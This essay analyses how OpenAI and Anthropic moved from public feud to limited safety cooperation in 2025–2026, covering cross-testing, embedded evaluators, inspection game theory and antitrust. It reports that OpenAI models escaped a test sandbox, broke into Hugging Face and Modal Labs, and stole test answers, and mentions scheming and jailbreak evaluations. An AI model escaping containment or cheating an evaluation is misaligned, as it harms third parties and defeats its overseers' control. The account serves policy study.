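In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior. Over the following winter and spring, their leaders insulted each other, clashed over the Pentagon and refused to join hands on a stage in India. Yet by the end of 2026, both companies had let outside evaluators into their offices, and OpenAI had disclosed safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Research on rival states suggests four possible causes of this cooperation: a shock, a concession by one side, a change of leader and help from a third party. Most of the events have exact dates, so readers can check whether they came before or after the cooperation.

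### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their results on August 27, 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released, so neither had to show the other an unreleased model. Both relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time.

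OpenAI found the Claude models very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In a difficult test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up. OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is supposed to obey. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest overall rates of scheming.

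According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models but did find reasons for concern. The o3 model was the most robust. The other three were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

Neither company risked much. The tests revealed little that could help a competitor catch up, and OpenAI had already launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the criticisms of its older ones came out. This fits the expectation that developers cooperate most readily when a broken promise would do little to change who leads. Hostility did not prevent the tests. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude that same month but kept an exception for safety evaluations. The feud became much worse in 2026, though, so the tests don't show what the companies would have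 done at its height.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to go further by negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* places the attempt before that year's security incidents. According to a Chinese summary of its reporting, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding, given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and barred both from keeping the other's data. The companies abandoned the deal, and nobody has publicly explained why.

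Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests possible obstacles. A tester learns where its competitor's model fails, and could use that model's answers to train its own. The reported terms would have eased both worries somewhat, because they left out unreleased models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. Legal liability may have been another obstacle. If a company releases a model after a competitor has warned it of a danger, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous".

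The Pentagon dispute is a simpler explanation, since it set the two companies against each other early in the same year. But it is unclear whether the dispute came first, because the date the talks ended is not known.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it might count as |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic discloses that its Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden software flaws | Shock |
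| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a global mechanism to pause AI development | Change of policy |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face | Shock |
| Late July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies sign a petition | Staff pressure |
| August 7 | OpenAI says it will slow work on its Astra model | Unilateral step |
| August 14 | Anthropic says it doesn't need to pause | No reciprocation |
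| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training | Unilateral step |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon publicly resigns from Anthropic | Staff pressure |
| September 12 | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman says OpenAI will follow | Concession and reply |
| September 14 | President Trump dismisses fears about AI as a hoax | Third party opposed |
| September 15 | OpenAI discloses talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Cooperation |
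| September 29 | AI companies sign the White House Accord | Third party involved |
| October 9 | OpenAI announces that it has fired three safety researchers | Setback, on one account |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that evaluators have started work | Pledge carried out |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces a pilot with four evaluators | Pledge partly carried out |
| December 3 | The White House announces deadlines for outside auditors | Third party involved |

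### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to steal the test answers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Nobody had told the models to attack either company.

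Within about a week, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, because each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition.

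OpenAI then slowed down alone. On August 7, it said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

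The timing of the break-in alone is almost no evidence that it brought the developers together, for the same reason that Diehl and Goertz's counts of shocks were weak evidence about the ends of rivalries. Axios lists three "jarring" disclosures, on April 7, June 4 and July 21. If the effect of each lasted 60 days, those periods covered every day from April 7 to September 19, so Amodei's pledge of September 12 would have come soon after a shock whatever caused it.

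The companies' stated reasons are better evidence. OpenAI attributed its new approach to two developments, the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Amodei also gave two reasons for changing his mind, the incident and the growing ability of AI to build the next generation of AI. He had little to lose by naming a competitor's failure, but he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI had more to lose by drawing attention to its own failure, so its explanation is somewhat more credible.

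The incident can't explain all of the cooperation. Anthropic had called for a pause mechanism in June, more than six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the two companies had tested each other's models a year earlier without any comparable shock. The break-in probably mattered most for OpenAI's decision to accept delays and new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

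Even so, OpenAI paused because it needed to secure its own research systems after a break-in, not to cooperate with a rival. It would have had good reason to do so even without Anthropic. Anthropic did not pause in return. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic had said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

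The incident did change what kind of cooperation would be useful. Apollo Research, an evaluator of AI models founded as a nonprofit, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Neither the 2025 tests nor the contract that the companies nearly signed covered unreleased models, so neither would have prevented the incident.

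In Thompson's account of how rivalries end, a shock leads each government to see the other as less threatening. The break-in seems instead to have led both companies to see their own technology as more dangerous. It gave Anthropic no reason to trust OpenAI more, and if anything a reason to trust it less. The American opening to China is a closer parallel, because those two governments still distrusted each other but had come to worry more about something else.

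### Amodei's pledge and what followed

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied in public and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent.

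Four days later, Amodei published his essay. It proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

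Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The pledge looks a lot like the first moves Osgood recommended, because it was public, small enough not to endanger the company, and easy for a rival to match.

But the cooperation appears to predate the pledge. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports. If that is right, the work began before both the essay and Coxon's resignation. Altman had also hinted at a joint plan in an interview the day before the essay appeared. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment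 on Lehane's account, so the timing rests on OpenAI's word. The pledge may still have mattered, because it gave Altman a specific public offer to accept or refuse.

Lehane also said that the three companies didn't need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety, but Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Both may be right, since sharing information about dangerous behavior is legally much safer than agreeing to slow down product development.

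An insincere company could easily have made the same pledge, so most of the evidence about Anthropic's intentions comes from what it did next. On October 15, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so giving it this access was a smaller step than giving it to an unfamiliar evaluator would have been.

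OpenAI took about a month longer and did less. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced a pilot with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

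NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for the removal of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

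Apollo did obtain the right to explain these limits publicly, and has used it. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly enough to prevent a firm conclusion.

OpenAI reciprocated in words within hours and in practice within about two months, but its step was smaller than the one it was answering. The talks between the three companies have produced much less that an outsider can check.

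### The same chief executives

Altman and Amodei led their companies throughout, so a change of leader can't explain the cooperation. Their mutual dislike had also done the most to define the feud. Mao and Nixon similarly reversed hostile policies while in office.

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic could replace the companies' chief executives. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the board that oversees Altman. Ehsan puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27 percent, which gives Microsoft influence but not the power to choose the chief executive. Anthropic's founders set up a trust with the power to select a majority of the company's directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

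In practice, a board also needs the staff's support to remove a chief executive. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Frontier developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace and whom competitors would gladly hire. If a chief executive has a coalition, as political scientists say heads of state do, it includes the research staff.

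The events of 2026 suggest that part of this coalition changed its mind. The petition's signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, as well as Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count for July 28 that uses LinkedIn figures for the size of each company:

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
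| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are small compared with the nine in ten OpenAI employees who backed Altman in 2023, although senior researchers were more likely than others to sign the petition. Amodei signed it too, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so it wasn't a revolt against management. It may have given the chief executives support for something they already wanted to do.

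Departures probably put more pressure on management than signatures did. By mid-August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two others who had led safety-related teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. That is a guess, but Altman did discuss a slowdown with employees in the week before Amodei's essay.

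The leaders and their supporters stayed the same, although some supporters came to want something different, so none of this is a change of coalition as Mattes and her co-authors define it. Rooney's finding that new coalitions help end rivalries therefore has little bearing on the case. Saunders's finding on institutional reform is a bit more relevant, because an embedded evaluator is a new institution inside a company. But Saunders thinks reform reassures a rival because it is hard to undo, and a company could end a pilot program with one decision.

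### The White House and the evaluators

The federal government became involved well before September. After Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper for new models. OpenAI told the administration in August that it was delaying Astra. But on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, the president belittled the idea of slowing down in a series of social media posts and called fears about AI "a hoax".

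Fifteen days later Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a November 2026 note, *What's In A Name?* According to Anthropic, the signers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised something close to this on September 12.

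The Accord therefore can't have caused those promises. It mainly extended a similar commitment to more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that on December 3 the White House named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

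Musk's company and OpenAI were in court against each other for much of the year, so it seems unlikely that they would have negotiated such a commitment directly. But each could make the commitment to the White House, which acted roughly as a mediator does when two governments can't be seen to concede to each other.

METR may be closer to a neutral third party than the White House is. It helped investigate the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request, and it now has agreements to work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It can therefore publish findings about each company that the other would not believe if they came from a press release.

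Its independence is open to question. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. He argues that evaluators who sit beside much better paid employees will be tempted to apply for jobs like theirs. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are there because the law requires it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which answers only part of this criticism.

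On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

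The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work. Without knowing what the dismissed employees shared, an outsider can't judge whether the punishment was fair. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluation harder, because an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may tell an evaluator less. Under OpenAI's rules, Apollo also can't publish what employees say until OpenAI confirms it, which won't encourage them to speak more freely.

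### Less flattering motives

The developers also had commercial and political reasons to cooperate, or at least to appear to.

**Stock offerings.** Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. A reputation for safety might attract investors, and a serious accident would scare them away. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that it wasn't strong enough to delay Anthropic's offering, which went ahead on November 19. OpenAI postponed its own offering and gave its safety work as the reason. That counts against attracting investors as its main motive, although it might have struggled to sell shares that autumn anyway. On November 30, after Anthropic had sold its shares, both companies announced further plans to limit the pace of development, which suggests that the offering wasn't Anthropic's only motive.

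**Regulatory advantage.** Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all favor Anthropic, which wants the government to require practices it has already adopted. Large companies can meet an evaluator's demands more easily than small ones. This may explain why Amodei wants the rules to be mandatory, but not why OpenAI would agree to rules that suited its main competitor. The two companies also want different rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

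**A common opponent.** OpenAI and Anthropic both warn about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models, many of them Chinese, also take customers from both companies. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that the two companies want rules that would keep competitors out. Shared opponents have brought rival states together before, so this explanation is worth taking seriously. It fits the joint lobbying the companies have done, but it wouldn't lead us to expect OpenAI to pause its own training, because a pause would give the makers of open-weight models more time to catch up.

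Public concern about AI grew quickly after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and Altman would have found it awkward to reject outside evaluators that week. This pressure may be why he publicly accepted them within hours and offered less in November, when he had to settle the details. But the petition, the August pause and, according to Lehane, the talks between the companies all came before concern surged.

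The break-in and the evidence about Astra together best explain OpenAI's pause, since both gave it an immediate problem to fix. The September pledges probably had several causes. Staff, the public and future investors all wanted to be reassured at the same time, and using outside evaluators was a way to do that without falling behind a competitor.

### How far the hostility has eased

The change is clearest between OpenAI and Anthropic. In February Altman called Anthropic's advertising dishonest, and within weeks Amodei accused him of lying. In September Altman publicly praised Amodei's proposal and promised to copy it. They still disagreed over whether to pause and over state legislation, but those disagreements were about policy, not each other's character.

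Relations between OpenAI and Musk have changed much less. Musk also welcomed Amodei's essay, and his company is one of the six that agreed to hire auditors, but his companies continued their antitrust case against OpenAI that same month. The two sides have accepted similar safety commitments while still fighting in court, so rivals can cooperate on safety without easing their other disputes.

Cooperation has hardly extended to the third rivalry, between American and Chinese developers. None of the six companies is Chinese, and coordination with China is the last of Amodei's three steps. The bill that would let American developers share safety information without antitrust risk would also let them share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

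De-escalation has to last, and less than three months passed between Altman's reply and the first week of December. Egypt and Israel had signed two limited agreements before Sadat went to Jerusalem, and nobody could have known from the first that a treaty would follow. At most, OpenAI and Anthropic are at a similar early stage. Their rivalry hasn't ended, since they still compete for the same customers, researchers and technical lead. Either could also withdraw from its arrangements with evaluators. Apollo's four months of access at OpenAI end in the spring of 2027, when OpenAI will have to decide whether to extend it, widen it to what Altman promised, or let it lapse.

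## What makes a safety agreement between competitors hold or fail

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far cooperated mostly in ways that require little sacrifice. If a company agreed to share its incidents and then hid one, it would avoid some embarrassment, but hiding the incident wouldn't help it build a better model.

Limits on capability are harder to agree on because each company could gain by cheating. If both promised to delay their next model and one secretly kept training, it could end up months ahead, with a better product and better tools for building the model after that. So the race might not slow down even if both companies wanted it to. Whether such a deal can hold depends largely on how quickly each company would find out that the other had broken it.

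### How fast an inspector has to be

Suppose two developers choose in every period whether to hold back or race, with these illustrative payoffs:

| What happens in a period | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back | 5 |
| Both hold back | 3 |
| Both race | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 |

If they played only once, both would race, because racing pays better whatever the other does. Repetition can change this. Suppose each developer holds back until it catches the other cheating, and then races forever. Let d be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with the present one, and k the number of periods before the other side discovers the cheating. A developer that keeps the deal gets 3 in every period. A cheat gets 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that. Keeping the deal is at least as good if

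3/(1 − d) ≥ 5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k/(1 − d), or d^k ≥ 0.5.

d has to be at least 0.5 if the other side notices a violation after one period, and at least 0.84 if noticing takes four periods.

A patient company with a d of 0.95 would keep the deal even if discovery took 13 periods. But the race may end sooner. Suppose each period brings a 20 percent chance that one developer gains a decisive lead, after which neither can punish the other. The effective weight on the next period is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Discovery is fast enough after two periods (0.76² = 0.58) but not after three (0.76³ = 0.44). If a period is three months, the deal can hold only if inspectors find cheating within six months.

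Even this is too optimistic if cheating also makes a developer more likely to win. Suppose winning is worth 20, and a developer that races alone has a 75 percent chance of winning when the race ends, instead of 50 percent. The prize then adds 3 per period to the cheating developer's payoff, but only 2 to each developer's payoff when both race or both comply. The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 become 8, 5 and 3. The condition tightens to d^k ≥ 0.6, and discovering the cheating after two periods is no longer fast enough.

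An inspector doesn't have to be certain of catching a cheat, though. With the original payoffs, the deal holds when the chance of catching one in any given period, q, is at least (1 − d)/d. For an effective weight d of 0.76, that is about 32 percent. A fallible inspector who checks every quarter could therefore do more good than a thorough one who reports once a year.

By the same arithmetic, developers can share incidents without much inspection. If hiding an incident gave a company 3.2 instead of 3, and the end of the arrangement would leave both companies with 2, the arrangement could still hold with a weight of 0.76 even if discovery took six periods.

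Another way to protect a deal is to make racing alone less attractive. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he has asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If a developer that raced alone lost enough researchers to cut its payoff from 5 to 4, the inspector would have four periods instead of two. This is weak evidence because Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but researchers did pressure their managements in the summer of 2026.

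All these results assume that a developer who catches the other cheating would respond by racing forever. If everyone expected the two companies to reconcile after a few months, cheating would be more tempting and inspection would have to be faster.

### What an inspector can tell a rival

Even an inspector who sees everything may not be able to share it with the inspected company's competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". A competitor such as OpenAI would have to rely on METR's judgment for many of the findings, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

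Checking whether a company has started a large training run is simpler than measuring how much AI has sped up its research, so an inspector might do it faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. The division of computing power looks the most useful for checking a pause, because a company that stopped a large run would have to put many chips to some other use. But a company could also continue the run and report it as other work, so an inspector would need to see what the chips were doing as well as the company's own reports.

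### A race between strangers

The repeated game assumes that players respond to what their rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation, analyzing the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

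A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. How much risk each player liked to take, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

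The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high.

Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, a barely significant result (p = 0.048). It was not significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that being ahead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before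 anyone relies on them.

We can't infer from the experiment how companies would behave. The players had moments to decide, while a chief executive has months. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, but a careless developer could harm people outside the race. The players also saw their opponent's last move immediately, which corresponds to the fastest inspection in the repeated game, and they had no agreement to keep or break.

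Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk and kept the competition the same in every group, so they did not test their conclusion that policy should reduce competitive pressure, though it may well be right.

### The antitrust obstacle

Researchers proposed an agreement to slow down well before the companies discussed one. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett suggested in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work on any model that failed. Other developers would then stop work on similar models until all of them had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett expected that some developers would not run the tests, and noted that by default nobody would monitor or enforce the scheme. They also warned that it might violate antitrust law.

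Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a court could easily see a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offense.

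Companies can test each other's models, report incidents and write technical standards while still competing, so these activities are legally safer, though not free of risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also discusses the danger of sharing commercially sensitive information. That danger would grow if companies tested each other's unreleased models. Fear of antitrust scrutiny may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

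It can be hard to tell a company's own decision from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead thinks that OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own. But it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and with that consent the two might have an illegal agreement.

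Antitrust law threatens the deals that most need outside enforcement. If an agreement is illegal, a court is unlikely to enforce it against a developer that cheats. Even if most safety agreements would be upheld in court, a company may decide that signing one isn't worth the legal risk.

Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law already puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses instead of three times as much, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable limits that respond to a specific danger.
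- Congress could extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, to dangers from frontier AI.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

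An exemption for sharing information would mostly help with cooperation that developers already manage. New guidelines or a favorable review would make a federal lawsuit less likely, but customers and competitors could still sue. Only the first proposal would directly protect a pause, but large companies could use a "safety" pause to keep prices high. Felstead's time limit and outside review are meant to prevent that.

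A law that set the limit itself would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by employees of frontier developers, made a related but more limited request, asking the government to help develop tools for slowing down.

### The promises so far

Without such a law, each developer can only make promises of its own and hope others respond. A promise helps sustain cooperation if the rival can observe whether the company keeps it, if an insincere company would lose too much by making it, and if it gives the rival a reason to hold back too.

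| Promise | Can a rival observe it? | Is it costly? | Does it depend on the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause policy of February 2026 | Hardly | Potentially very | On how close the rival is, not on its restraint |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Only through an inspector | Moderately | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Only through an inspector | Slightly | No |
| OpenAI's proposed common limits | Partly | Not until a limit binds | Not explicitly |

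Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready for the next model, largely regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a promise to delay only while it believes it is well ahead. The change made a pause less likely, and critics saw it as a retreat. But the old pledge would not have sustained cooperation in the repeated game either, because a rival that expects Anthropic to hold back whatever happens gets 5 by racing and faces no retaliation.

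A better replacement would have been a promise to hold back as long as competitors did. Under the new policy, a competitor that slows down gets no promise of restraint in return and can't observe what Anthropic believes about its own lead.

**The training delay.** In his November 30 essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the main reasons were to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

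Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can use the time to find better ways of training.

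These estimates measure different things. Releasing its next model six weeks late could lose Anthropic customers even if the delay hardly changed when dangerous AI arrives. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

The delay has two weaknesses as a costly signal. Better protection against theft is in Anthropic's own interest, so even a company that cared only about winning might have paused for it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also pointed out that outsiders can't easily distinguish a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, though another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could establish whether the pause was real if the company let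 them publish their findings.

**The waiting period.** Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement. He calls the wait an experiment and proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

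Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days while AI took over more and more of its own development, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. So the short wait would do more than the longer training delay, which doesn't apply again to every new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

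The waiting period helps build trust because Anthropic has to keep the promise repeatedly. After each new model, an inspector could check internal records to see whether anyone had used it too early. The difficult cases would involve judging an experiment's purpose, since the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

**OpenAI's common limits.** In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

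perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one in two, its perplexity would fall to 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. Lower is better for both measures.

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out the wider plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would let developers pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone independent judges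 them.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic reciprocated on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published its figures. The exchange resembles the start of Osgood's plan, in which one side takes a small, visible step and the other responds with a similar one.

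Kaplan was less keen on using the measure as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. His figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
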